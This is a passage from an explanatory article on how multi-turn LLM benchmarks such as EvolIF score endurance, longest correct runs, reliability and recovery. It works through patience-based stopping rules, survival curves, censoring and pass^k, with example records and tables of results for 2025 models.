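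The answer doesn't cover the rest of the rule, in which every failure removes one point and every correct turn restores them all, whatever the value of P. Jia and colleagues also describe the procedure as a way to mirror real-world interactions, and for that purpose these assumptions matter as much as P. The average length of 19 turns is useful for comparing GPT-5 with other models on the same test, but not for predicting how long people would stay.

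### What the rule simplifies

Treating all failures alike can favor a model that hardly any user would prefer. Suppose one model gets three turns entirely right and then meets four out of five constraints in each of the next three. Its conversation ends at turn 6, with a CSR of 90%. Another model repeatedly misses every constraint for two turns and then gets the third entirely right. Its conversation never ends, although its CSR and ISR are both only 33%.

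A tester could fix this by deducting patience in proportion to the share of constraints missed. The first model would then lose only a fifth of a point per failed turn. But users don't always value constraints equally. Invalid JSON can make a reply useless to the program that reads it, while a slightly formal tone may not bother anyone. With a simple pass or fail, the tester at least doesn't have to invent a deduction for every constraint, as Zhang and colleagues had to do for every kind of step. They present their simulated personalities as stress tests, not estimates of how common such users are.

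The full reset is harder to defend as a description of people. It allows the second model in the example to continue forever, but if each correct turn restored only one point, that model would stop at turn 5. The works Jia and colleagues cite on patience include a 2015 psychology paper on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. If chatbot users react similarly, they will remember earlier failures even after a good reply. In the real programming conversations, users who became dissatisfied early on seldom became satisfied again, which fits this account. But that may be because the later replies were also poor, so it isn't direct evidence of how people respond to a good one.

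The reset also applies across topics. Suppose the model twice fails to start the playground song with "kids", and the user then asks for a description of an Indian restaurant. A correct description restores all three points, even though the song is still wrong. When the user returns to the song, the model has three more chances. In the published examples, a new topic starts with a single constraint, so a change of topic probably often restores the points a model has lost. Every model gets the same script, though, so this affects how realistic the lengths are more than how fair the comparison is.

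Every user in EvolIF also has the same patience for every task. The personas change how users write but not how soon they leave. In *DEUS*, Li and colleagues instead assumed that people expect a simple task, such as checking the weather, to go smoothly but will tolerate small mistakes in a complicated one. A budget of this kind fitted their data fairly well. They used 1,200 conversations between paid volunteers and dialogue systems to estimate how much patience users start with and how much of it they lose. In a separate set of conversations, the estimated patience left at the end was higher when the volunteers rated the replies as more appropriate. But some successful conversations ended with no patience left, which shouldn't happen under the theory. Li and colleagues suggest that paid volunteers may not leave when an ordinary user would.

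Because EvolIF's user follows a script and never reacts to a failure, three failed turns in a row aren't three attempts at the same request. The evidence about when real users leave mostly concerns people who keep trying to get one problem solved, so it doesn't directly apply to a rule that stops the conversation after three consecutive failures.

This difference changes what a long conversation means. In *MonitrLLM*, 30% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, against 12% of those with a single message. Ojewale and colleagues see extra turns as a sign of difficulty, because people often need them to repair a bad answer. In EvolIF, the user always has a new request ready, and only a correct turn can delay the end of the conversation.

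## Endurance: how long a model keeps a conversation going

Under the patience rule, a better model answers more turns before the conversation stops, so testers can score it by totals as well as percentages. For each conversation, Jia and colleagues add up all turns, partial credit and correct turns.

### Turns, partial credit and correct turns

Let D be the number of conversations in a test. With N turns in all and sₜ of kₜ constraints met at turn t, as before, the three counts are:

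Turns survived = N / D

Partial credit = (1/D) × Σ (sₜ / kₜ)

Correct turns = (number of turns where sₜ = kₜ) / D

CSR and ISR use the same sums but divide them by the number of turns. The counts and the percentages are therefore linked:

Partial credit = turns survived × CSR

Correct turns = turns survived × ISR

For GPT-5, 19.32 turns at an ISR of 72.91% gives 14.09 correct turns. The average length, CSR and ISR determine all three counts, so the counts aren't three independent pieces of evidence about a model.

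Here are the counts for records A and B from the patience rule. The partial credit assumes that every turn had four constraints and every failed reply met three of them.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns survived | 12 | 9 |
| Partial credit | 10.5 | 8.25 |
| Correct turns | 6 | 6 |

A's lead of three turns consists entirely of failed turns, which raw length counts the same as correct ones. Raw length also gives every model a few points regardless of performance. With P = 3, a model that gets every turn wrong still lasts three turns, although its count of correct turns would be zero.

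Partial credit falls between the two. A model that always meets three of four constraints would last three turns and score 2.25 points, although a strict user would have rejected every reply.

Raw length is still the right count for finding out how long the simulated user stays and how many replies a tester has to pay for. The number of correct turns is a better measure of how much usable work a model will do.

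### Results for ten models from 2025

The table gives the ACL results at P = 3. The last column is the difference between turns survived and correct turns.

| Model | Turns survived | Partial credit | Correct turns | Failed turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.32 | 17.11 | 14.09 | 5.23 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 16.36 | 14.11 | 11.41 | 4.95 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.75 | 9.19 | 7.17 | 4.58 |
| Kimi-K2 | 10.16 | 7.82 | 5.99 | 4.17 |
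| Qwen3-235B | 10.02 | 7.66 | 5.80 | 4.22 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 9.52 | 7.29 | 5.50 | 4.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.64 | 6.32 | 4.62 | 4.02 |
| Seed-1.6 | 8.21 | 5.78 | 4.20 | 4.01 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 8.10 | 5.21 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.86 | 5.37 | 3.91 | 3.95 |

GPT-5 had the most failed turns per conversation because its conversations went on longer, but the number varied little across models, from 3.95 to 5.23. If the rule stopped every conversation, three of those failures came at the end, which leaves about two earlier failures per conversation for GPT-5 and about one for Mistral-Large-3.

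In practice, the objection to raw length has little effect on this ranking. GPT-5 outlasted Mistral-Large-3 by 11.46 turns, and 10.18 of those were correct. The only change in order is at the bottom, where Llama-4-Maverick lasted slightly longer than Mistral-Large-3 but received less partial credit and had almost exactly the same number of correct turns.

Raw length makes the models look more alike than they are, because it counts four or five failed turns for each. GPT-5 lasted about 2.5 times as long as Mistral-Large-3 but produced 3.6 times as many correct turns.

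### Survival curves

Jia and colleagues also plot a survival curve for each model, which shows the percentage of conversations still running at each turn, up to turn 50. The curve starts at 100% and can only fall.

The area under the curve is the average length. To see why, take a test with only two conversations, records A and B. Both are running at turns 1 to 9, so the curve is at 100% for nine turns. Only A is running at turns 10 to 12, so the curve is at 50% for three turns. The area is 9 × 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 10.5, which is also the average of 12 and 9. In general, each conversation adds one to the count at every turn it reaches, so adding up the curve turn by turn gives:

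Average length = share running at turn 1 + share running at turn 2 + share running at turn 3 + …

The curve shows when a model declines, which the average leaves out. MiniMax-M2 kept pace with GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro at first, but fell sharply after turn 10 and by turn 15 looked like the models ranked just below it. It would therefore suit short jobs better, and long jobs worse, than you would expect from its average of 11.75 turns.

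Jia and colleagues report that half of the top models' conversations had ended by about turn 15, and half of the other models' by about turn 10. GPT-5's average of 19.32 turns is well above 15, so a minority of long conversations must be raising it. Turn 10 seems late as a halfway point for the weakest models, whose conversations averaged only about eight turns.

### Conversations that never finish

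Long conversations affect the average most, and they are also the most likely to hit a turn limit. If a test stops at turn 30, a conversation that would have lasted 80 turns counts as 30. The average therefore leaves out the part of the survival curve beyond the limit. Every 10% of conversations cut off ten turns early lowers the average by one turn.

*SPINE*, the sycophancy test with a limit of 25 turns, shows how much this can matter. Tang and colleagues calculated the average turn at which a model collapsed under five limits, counting conversations without a collapse as ending at the limit. These are the results for questions with a false premise.

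| Limit | GPT-5.6 Terra: average turn | Still holding out | Gemini 3.1 Pro: average turn | Still holding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 75% | 4.2 | 49% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 55% | 5.4 | 7% |
| 15 | 10.4 | 47% | 5.7 | 4% |
| 20 | 12.7 | 42% | 5.9 | 3% |
| 25 | 14.7 | 35% | 6.0 | 3% |

With a limit of five turns, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra look almost equal, but with a limit of 25, GPT-5.6 Terra lasts more than twice as long. At 25 turns, Gemini's average has nearly stopped rising because almost all its conversations have ended. GPT-5.6 Terra's average is still rising by two turns for every five added to the limit, so its value without a limit is unknown. A limit therefore favors weak models, because it mainly cuts short the strong models' conversations.

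The restricted mean survival time is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen limit. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used it for a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward and end the episode or keep waiting for a larger one. The restricted mean was 16.47 steps. More than four in five of the models' runs lasted all 20 steps, so the mean depends mostly on the 20-step limit and is not a good estimate of when the models' patience runs out.

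If every conversation has the same limit, the survival curve is correct up to that point and simply stops there. It is harder to draw when conversations have different limits, for example because some scripts contain more requests than others. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to the safety of multi-turn conversations. For each turn i, take the number of conversations still under observation, nᵢ, and the number that fail there, dᵢ. The estimated share surviving beyond turn t is:

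S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

A conversation whose script ends before patience runs out is left out of the count for later turns, but it isn't treated as a failure. Suppose patience runs out at turns 10, 30 and 40 in three conversations, while a fourth reaches the end of its script at turn 20. If the fourth is treated as if patience ran out at turn 20, the average is 25 turns. With the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the estimated share of conversations still going is 100% up to turn 10, 75% up to turn 30 and 37.5% up to turn 40, so the average is 28.75 turns. This assumes that the fourth conversation would have gone about as well as those that continued, which is reasonable if a script's length is unrelated to its difficulty.

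Jia and colleagues don't report how many EvolIF conversations ended for lack of requests, so the size of this problem is uncertain there. If any of GPT-5's did, its true average is above 19.32 turns. The weaker models' averages are probably close to correct, because few of their conversations would have lasted long enough to reach a limit.

### The drops at turns 4–5 and 11–12

All ten curves fall most steeply at about the same turns, 4–5 and 11–12. Jia and colleagues interpret these drops as a shared "complexity ceiling", where models begin to lose track of interleaved topics and instructions. This explanation is plausible for the second drop but much less so for the first.

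With P = 3, no conversation can end before turn 3, so every model's curve starts flat. It then drops at turn 3, when all the conversations that began with three failures end. If a model fails each turn at random with probability 0.5, 12.5% of its conversations end at turn 3 and 6.25% end at each of turns 4, 5 and 6. The drop at turn 3 is twice as large because ending there takes only three failures, while ending at turn 4 takes a correct turn followed by three failures.

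Conversations that ended at turn 3 first disappear from a plot of conversations still running at turn 4, so the rule would produce a sudden early drop even if the requests never became harder. It doesn't explain all of the observed drop, which continues into turn 5, and the published plot is too coarse to show how much the rule contributes. Jia and colleagues link the gap at turn 4 between the top three models and the rest to the rapid loss of patience, but they still interpret turns 4–5 as a limit on what models can track.

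Nothing in the rule would cause a second drop at turns 11–12, and that drop is, if anything, more severe than it looks on the plot. A fall from 100% to 85% looks larger than a fall from 60% to 51%, but in both cases 15% of the remaining conversations ended. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long models withstand hostile questioning, defines this kind of risk, called the hazard, as the chance of a first wrong answer in a given round if there has been none before. By turn 11, the weaker models had lost about half their conversations, so a drop of the same height as the first meant roughly twice the risk.

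It is hard to tell what caused the drop. Every model received the same 150 scripts, so a cluster of hard requests would produce a drop at the same point for all of them, just as a common limit on memory would. The failures behind the drop must have started earlier, because a conversation that ends at turn 12 began its final run of failures at turn 10.

The first version of EvolIF gives a reason to suspect that the scripts cause the drop. In that version, which had 50 different conversations, Jia and colleagues found the steepest drops beyond turn 30 for the best models and around turn 15 for the middle group. GPT-5's average length was almost the same in both versions, 18.54 and 19.32 turns, so if the drop marked a fixed limit of the model, it should have stayed near the same turn. However, the larger version also has more kinds of constraint, so a real limit could have appeared earlier because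 the requests became complicated sooner. Testing a new set of scripts with the same kinds of constraint would help settle this, because if the drop moved again, the scripts would be the likely cause.

### How long conversations would last if failures were independent

To see how the patience rule affects conversation length, suppose a model fails each turn with the same probability q, regardless of earlier turns. Let L(P) be the expected number of turns until it fails P times in a row.

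To fail P times in a row, the model first has to fail P − 1 times in a row, which takes L(P − 1) turns on average. Then comes one more turn. With chance q the model fails it and the conversation ends. Otherwise the turn is correct, patience returns to its maximum and the whole wait begins again. So:

L(P) = L(P − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × L(P)

Solving for L(P) gives (L(P − 1) + 1) / q. Since L(0) is zero, L(1) is 1/q, L(2) is 1/q + 1/q², and so on. The sum is:

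L(P) = (1 − qᴾ) / ((1 − q) × qᴾ)

A model that fails 30% of its turns would last 3.3 turns on average with P = 1, 14.4 with P = 2 and 51.5 with P = 3. Each extra point of patience makes the conversation more than three times as long, and the effect is stronger for better models. At a failure rate of 10%, the averages would be 10, 110 and 1,110 turns.

Measured endurance grows much more slowly with P than it would if failures were independent. In the first version of EvolIF, GPT-5 averaged 8.04 turns with P = 1, 14.08 with P = 2 and 18.54 with P = 3. An average of 8.04 turns until the first failure corresponds to a per-turn failure rate q of about 12.4%. If that rate had applied independently at every turn, GPT-5 would have lasted about 73 turns with P = 2 and about 590 with P = 3.

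A turn limit could explain some of the shortfall, since no test would have let a conversation run for 590 turns. The table shows what the same failure rate predicts if every conversation stops at turn 50 or turn 30.

| Patience | Predicted, no limit | Predicted, limit of 50 | Predicted, limit of 30 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.04 |
| 2 | 73 | 37 | 25 | 14.08 |
| 3 | 590 | 48 | 29 | 18.54 |

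Even a limit of 30 turns leaves a large gap. The limit would have to be about 15 turns for P = 2 and 19 turns for P = 3 to produce the observed averages. But with P = 3, nearly 20% of the two best models' conversations were still running at turn 25.

The starting point of the calculation is also sound, because no limit shortened the conversations with P = 1. At that setting, a conversation stopped by the rule has exactly one failed turn, while one cut off by a limit would have none. The average was exactly 1.00 failed turns for every model.

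Assuming that some conversations were easier than others makes the prediction worse. If GPT-5 failed 10% of turns in half of the conversations and 50% in the other half, the average length with P = 1 would be 6 turns. A single failure rate with that same average would give 258 turns with P = 3, but the mixture would give 562, because the easy conversations would go on for so long.

The larger ACL test shows the same pattern. With P = 3, GPT-5 lasted 19.32 turns and failed 27% of its turns. If its failures were independent, it would have had to fail about 44% to stop that early. Mistral-Large-3 lasted 7.86 turns and failed 50%, but independent failures would require a rate of about 64%. Both models' failures must therefore have been concentrated in runs.

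There are two likely reasons. One failure may make the next more likely, for instance because the constraint the model missed still applies. Or requests may become harder as constraints accumulate, so that a model fails rarely at first and often later. The average lengths are consistent with either explanation, and both may be true.

This makes it risky to estimate a model's endurance at one level of patience from its endurance at another. Testers can instead run the test once at the highest level they care about. Because EvolIF's user doesn't react to failures, the same record contains the results for lower levels. Record A, which stops at turn 12 with P = 3, would have stopped at turn 8 with P = 2 and at turn 3 with P = 1, but a result for P = 4 would require sending more requests.

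## Stability and reliability: unbroken runs and the share of correct turns

Stability is the longest unbroken run of correct turns, and reliability is the share of turns that are correct. Both come from the same record of correct and failed turns as endurance. "Stability" is used here as in the first version of EvolIF, although the ACL version uses the word for the share of correct turns.

The unit usually shows whether a writer using "stability" means the longest run or the share of correct turns. GPT-5's "stability" of 66.40% in the ACL abstract must be a share, since runs are counted in turns. But the ACL version isn't fully consistent. In its discussion of results, Jia and colleagues still credit GPT-5 with "exceptional stability" for its longest run, and in an appendix they describe ISR as a measure of overall reliability.

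### The longest correct run

For conversation d, let L_d be the largest number of correct turns in a row. Over D conversations:

Stability = (1/D) × Σ L_d

Here again are the two invented records from the patience rule, with 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a failed one:

Record A: 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0

Record B: 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0

A's longest run is turns 4 to 6, so it scores 3. B's is turns 1 to 6, so it scores 6, and the average for the two is 4.5. Both records contain six correct turns, but a user who passes replies on without checking them, starting at the beginning of the longest run, would pass on twice as many correct replies with B before passing on a mistake.

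The table gives the ACL results for ten models from 2025. The last column is the number of correct turns minus the longest run.

| Model | Longest run | Correct turns in all | Correct turns outside the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80 | 14.09 | 5.29 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.17 | 11.41 | 4.24 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 4.77 | 7.17 | 2.40 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.13 | 5.99 | 1.86 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 4.13 | 5.50 | 1.37 |
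| Qwen3-235B | 3.97 | 5.80 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.38 | 4.62 | 1.24 |
| Seed-1.6 | 2.95 | 4.20 | 1.25 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 2.83 | 3.91 | 1.08 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.76 | 3.90 | 1.14 |

Jia and colleagues give MiniMax-M2's score as 4.77 in their table of results but 4.01 in the text. The table is probably right, because in the text they call MiniMax-M2 the leading open-source model on this score, and 4.01 would put it behind Kimi-K2, which is also open.

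Most of a model's correct turns fall within its longest unbroken run. The four weakest models averaged about one correct turn outside that run, so for them its length adds little information beyond the count of correct turns.

The longest unbroken run is often the opening one. The first version of EvolIF includes results for a patience of 1, where the conversation ends at the first failure, so every correct turn belongs to the opening run. GPT-5 averaged 7.04 correct turns at that setting, compared with an average longest run of 9.46 at a patience of 3. For all ten models in that version, the opening run was 67% to 79% as long as the longest run. Stability therefore mostly measures how long a model lasts before its first mistake, with some credit for a longer run later.

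### What a maximum leaves out

Because the longest run is a maximum, it tends to grow with the number of turns, even when the model's accuracy stays the same. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each turn right, regardless of earlier turns, its longest run would average 4.5 turns in a 10-turn conversation, 6.3 in a 20-turn conversation and about 8 in a 40-turn conversation.

This matters in EvolIF because conversations differ in length. GPT-5's averaged about 19 turns and Mistral-Large-3's about eight. For the model with 70% accuracy, going from eight turns to 19 would lengthen the longest run by about 2.2 turns. GPT-5's lead was 5.97 turns, so length alone probably explains less than half of it. Conversation length and longest run can't be fully separated, since a long run of correct turns also makes a conversation longer.

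For the same reason, stability depends on the patience setting. With a patience of 1, the conversation in record A would stop at turn 3, and its longest run would be 2 turns. With more patience, it reaches the run of 3 turns that begins at turn 4. Raising patience can lengthen the longest run but never shorten it.

The length of the longest run also doesn't measure what happens outside that run. One conversation might have eight correct turns and then three failures, ending at turn 11. Another might start with the same eight correct turns, then go through four rounds of two failures and a success, and end with three failures at turn 23. Both have a longest run of 8, but 73% of turns are correct in the first conversation and 52% in the second.

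Finally, the longest run is sensitive to single grading errors. If the grader wrongly failed B's turn 4, B's longest run would drop from 6 to 3, but its share of correct turns only from 67% to 56%. The same error at turn 1 would shorten the run by only one turn.

### The share of correct turns

For conversation d, let c_d be the number of correct turns and N_d the total number of turns. Reliability is the average of their ratio:

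Reliability = (1/D) × Σ (c_d / N_d)

Record A has 6 correct turns out of 12, or 0.50. Record B has 6 out of 9, or 0.67. Unlike the longest run, this score counts every turn but ignores their order. Any rearrangement of A's twelve turns that still ended at turn 12 would score 0.50.

The patience rule puts a ceiling on reliability. A conversation that runs out of patience ends with P failed turns, so at most N − P of its N turns can be correct:

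Highest possible share = (N − P) / N

With P = 3, the ceiling depends on length as follows.

| Turns in the conversation | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible share | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 85% | 95% |

Record B is at its ceiling because its only failures are the three that end it. Record A is well below its ceiling of 75%. A share of 67% can therefore be the best possible result for a short conversation but a mediocre one for a long conversation. The ceiling doesn't apply to conversations that end because the requests run out, so these can reach a share of 100%.

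The final failures lower ISR most for weak models, because their conversations are short. If the rule stopped every conversation, each one ended with three failed turns, out of an average of 7.86 turns for Mistral-Large-3 and 19.32 for GPT-5. Without those turns, the pooled share of correct turns is 86% for GPT-5 and 80% for Mistral-Large-3, a gap of six points compared with 23 in ISR. The other eight models fall between 76% and 86%.

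This subtraction overstates accuracy because it removes only failures. A model with a 50% chance of getting each turn right would come out at 64%. Still, the narrow range suggests that these models were similarly accurate until their last three turns, and differed mainly in how soon those turns came.

### Averaging over conversations or over turns

GPT-5's reliability was 66.40% and its ISR was 72.91%, although both measure the share of correct turns in the same conversations. They differ because ISR pools all the turns before dividing, which gives long conversations more weight.

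Suppose a model has two conversations. One ends after three failed turns, and the other has 21 correct turns out of 27. Reliability averages the two shares, 0% and 78%, which gives 39%. ISR pools the turns, and 21 of 30 are correct, which gives 70%. The failed conversation therefore has half the weight in reliability but only a tenth in ISR.

Under the patience rule, long conversations tend to be the ones in which the model does well, so reliability is generally the lower figure, as it was for every model in the ACL results.

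| Model | ISR | Reliability | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.91% | 66.40% | 6.51 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 69.72% | 60.81% | 8.91 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 60.98% | 54.54% | 6.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 58.99% | 48.43% | 10.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.88% | 47.47% | 10.41 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 57.77% | 46.03% | 11.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.47% | 44.42% | 9.05 |
| Seed-1.6 | 51.18% | 39.43% | 11.75 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 49.70% | 38.56% | 11.14 |
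| Llama-4-Maverick | 48.15% | 39.37% | 8.78 |

Chance alone can produce a gap of this size, so the differences don't show that some scripts are much harder than others. With P = 3, a model with a 50% chance of getting each turn right on every script would have an ISR of 50% over many conversations, but a reliability of only about 40%. Reliability is lower because a conversation that ends early after an unlucky start has a low share of correct turns, yet counts as much as one that lasted 40 turns.

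The right average depends on what someone wants to know. A company estimating what share of its replies will be faulty needs ISR, because long conversations contain more of those replies. Someone asking how well a typical conversation goes needs reliability, because each user should count equally, whether their conversation collapsed after three turns or lasted 30. Jia and colleagues prefer reliability as an overall score.

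ISR is safer than reliability for comparing results across different levels of patience. If failures are independent and equally likely at every turn, changing the stopping rule doesn't change ISR on average, but it does change reliability. When every conversation has the same number of turns, the two averages are equal, so either can be used.

### Reliability over repeated runs

EvolIF's reliability score measures how often a model succeeds within a conversation. In much other research, "reliability" means whether a model succeeds again when it repeats the same task. Two runs of a task can end differently because language models choose their words partly at random, and EvolIF's score does not measure that variation.

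Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used measure of repeatability called pass^k ("pass hat k"). Their benchmark tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, for instance by exchanging an item in an order. A program checks whether the right changes are in the database at the end. Pass^k is the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task had c successes in n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all of them:

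pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With k = 1, pass^k is the ordinary success rate. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. A shop needs pass^k because each customer gets only one attempt.

A small example shows how much the two meanings of reliability can differ. Suppose two models each run the same ten-turn script four times. The last reply is the finished document, so a run succeeds if that reply is correct.

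| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Run 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Run 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Run 4 | 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Share of correct turns | 90% | 50% |
| Runs that succeed | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| pass^2 | 17% | 100% |
| pass^4 | 0% | 100% |

Model X is reliable within each conversation, but users couldn't count on it to deliver the document. Only two of its runs succeed, so just one of the six possible pairs of runs (17%) contains two successes. Model Y delivers the document every time, but it fails every other turn, which would frustrate anyone who read its replies along the way.

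Measured success rates fall sharply when a model must complete a task every time over several runs. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks in an average run, but Yao and colleagues put its chance of completing a task in eight runs out of eight below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been only about 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

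Newer models do better on average, but their results still vary between runs of the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as updating an insurance claim or changing a booking, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs and completed 47.53% of tasks in all 20. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.37% of runs but completed only 17.60% of tasks in all 20. The two models were therefore nine points apart in average success but 30 points apart in consistent success. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time.

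Some researchers use "reliability" only for this second quality. For example, the 2026 paper *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* measures capability by average success and reliability by success in every run.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Another approach is to measure the spread between good and bad runs. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks, including programming and school mathematics, and split each instruction into pieces. In one, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Over the next turns the user reveals how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. Fifteen models from 2025 or earlier attempted each task ten times, both in this form and with the whole instruction in one message. Each run received a score from 0 to 100, from which the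 researchers calculated:

Aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Reliability = 100 − unreliability

When models received the instruction in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, but unreliability rose by 112%. Scores for good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models making early guesses and failing to recover from them.

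Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version that a conversation gets the score of its best answer. The share of correct turns therefore doesn't affect these scores, and a right answer after four wrong ones gets full marks. The conversation also stops at the first right answer, whereas an EvolIF conversation stops after repeated wrong ones.

The percentiles need careful interpretation when a run can only pass or fail, as in four of the six kinds of task. Under the usual percentile calculation, nine successes in ten runs give an unreliability of 10, while anything from two to eight successes gives 100. Aptitude is 100 in all these cases. If a model went from ten successes to six, the decline would therefore count entirely as unreliability, with no loss of aptitude. The contrast between a small loss of aptitude and a large rise in unreliability is thus partly a product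 of the definitions, although the results do show that models could still complete many of the tasks on a good run.

The distinction is more informative when answers can earn partial credit. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies it to question answering, running each question five times and scoring answers on a sliding scale. When models answered from memory, spreading the question over several turns lowered their best results but left the spread across runs unchanged. When they could look up documents, their best results held steady but the spread increased sharply. An average score would have shown a decline in the first case but could have hidden much of the increased spread in the second.

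Reducing randomness improves reliability less in a conversation than in a single reply. Laban and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but in conversations it stayed around 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also at its lowest. Models can still give different replies to the same input at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

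Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline in these conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to misunderstanding between user and model rather than to model unreliability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) offers some evidence that the problem isn't fundamental, since training five small open models on their own single-turn behaviour largely closed the gap. Neither finding applies directly to EvolIF, where a model can satisfy the current constraints without waiting for missing information.

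A benchmark's averages can be steady even when individual runs vary. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, two runs of the same scenario got different pass or fail verdicts about a quarter of the time. These differences largely cancelled out, so each model's failure rate stayed within three to five points. EvolIF's averages could be similarly steady even if individual conversations ended at very different turns each time.

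Jia and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same conversation, so we can't tell from GPT-5's reliability of 66.40% how much its result on any one script would vary. Because EvolIF's requests are fixed, a tester could easily measure this by running each script several times. They could then report the average share of correct turns and the share of scripts on which the model got past turn 10 in every run.

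## Recovery: returning to correct answers after a failed turn

Recovery is the share of failed turns that are immediately followed by a correct one. It gives a more direct indication of whether a model's failures come singly or in runs, which the share of correct turns doesn't show. In EvolIF's results, recovery is the lowest score for every model, partly because of the stopping rule.

### The score and the results

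For conversation d, let F_d be the number of failed turns that have another turn after them, and let R_d be the number of those where the next turn is correct. Over D conversations:

Recovery = (1/D) × Σ (R_d / F_d)

A failure on the last turn doesn't count, because the model gets no chance to recover from it. Here are the scores for the two invented records from the patience rule:

| | Failed turns with a turn after them | Next turn correct | Recovery |
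|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 3, 7, 8, 10, 11 | After 3 and 8 | 2/5, or 40% |
| Record B | 7, 8 | Never | 0/2, or 0% |

The average of the two is 20%, while pooling the turns first would give 2/7, or 29%. A model that fails twice before recovering also gets only half credit for that run, as A does at turns 7 to 9.

Jia and colleagues report these scores for ten models from 2025, at P = 3:

| Model | Recovery |
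|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.09% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 27.50% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 24.29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 19.52% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 19.05% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 16.01% |
| Seed-1.6 | 15.90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.87% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.79% |

They describe this as a widespread lack of resilience and "a primary factor" in conversations ending early. The second point nearly restates the rule for ending a conversation. At P = 3, a conversation ends when a model fails and then fails to recover twice in a row, so models that seldom recover must have short conversations unless they seldom fail.

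### How the stopping rule lowers the score

Of the P failed turns that end a conversation, all but the last have another failed turn after them, so they add P − 1 failures to recover. If the model recovered K times earlier on, its score can be at most:

Highest possible recovery = K / (K + P − 1)

At P = 3, the maximum score is 33% for a conversation with one recovery, 50% with two and 80% with eight. Record A has two recoveries, so its score of 40% is not far below the 50% maximum. At P = 1 the score is undefined, because the only failure comes on the last turn and the formula divides zero by zero. It is also undefined for a conversation that reaches the end of its requests without a failure.

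To see the size of the effect, take a model that gets each turn right with probability 40%, regardless of what came before. Its true chance of a correct turn after a failed one is therefore 40%. At P = 3, each run of failures can go three ways:

| After the first failure | Chance | Recoveries | Failed turns counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next turn is correct | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| The model fails once more, then gets a turn right | 24% | 1 | 2 |
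| The model fails twice more and the conversation ends | 36% | 0 | 2 |

In 36% of conversations, the first run of failures is also the last, so they score zero. They count as much in the average as long conversations with many recoveries, which lowers the average score over all possible conversations to 27.7%. The pooled rate does not have this bias. The model averages 1.78 recoveries from 4.44 chances, which gives a pooled rate of 40%.

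The same calculation for other models gives:

| True chance of a correct turn after a failed one | Average recovery score at P = 3 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 37% |

Only turns that follow a failure enter the score, so these figures don't depend on how well the model does after a correct turn. They can serve as a rough correction for accurate and inaccurate models alike. GPT-5's score of 29.09% corresponds to a true recovery chance of about 42%, and Mistral-Large-3's 15.79% to about 25%.

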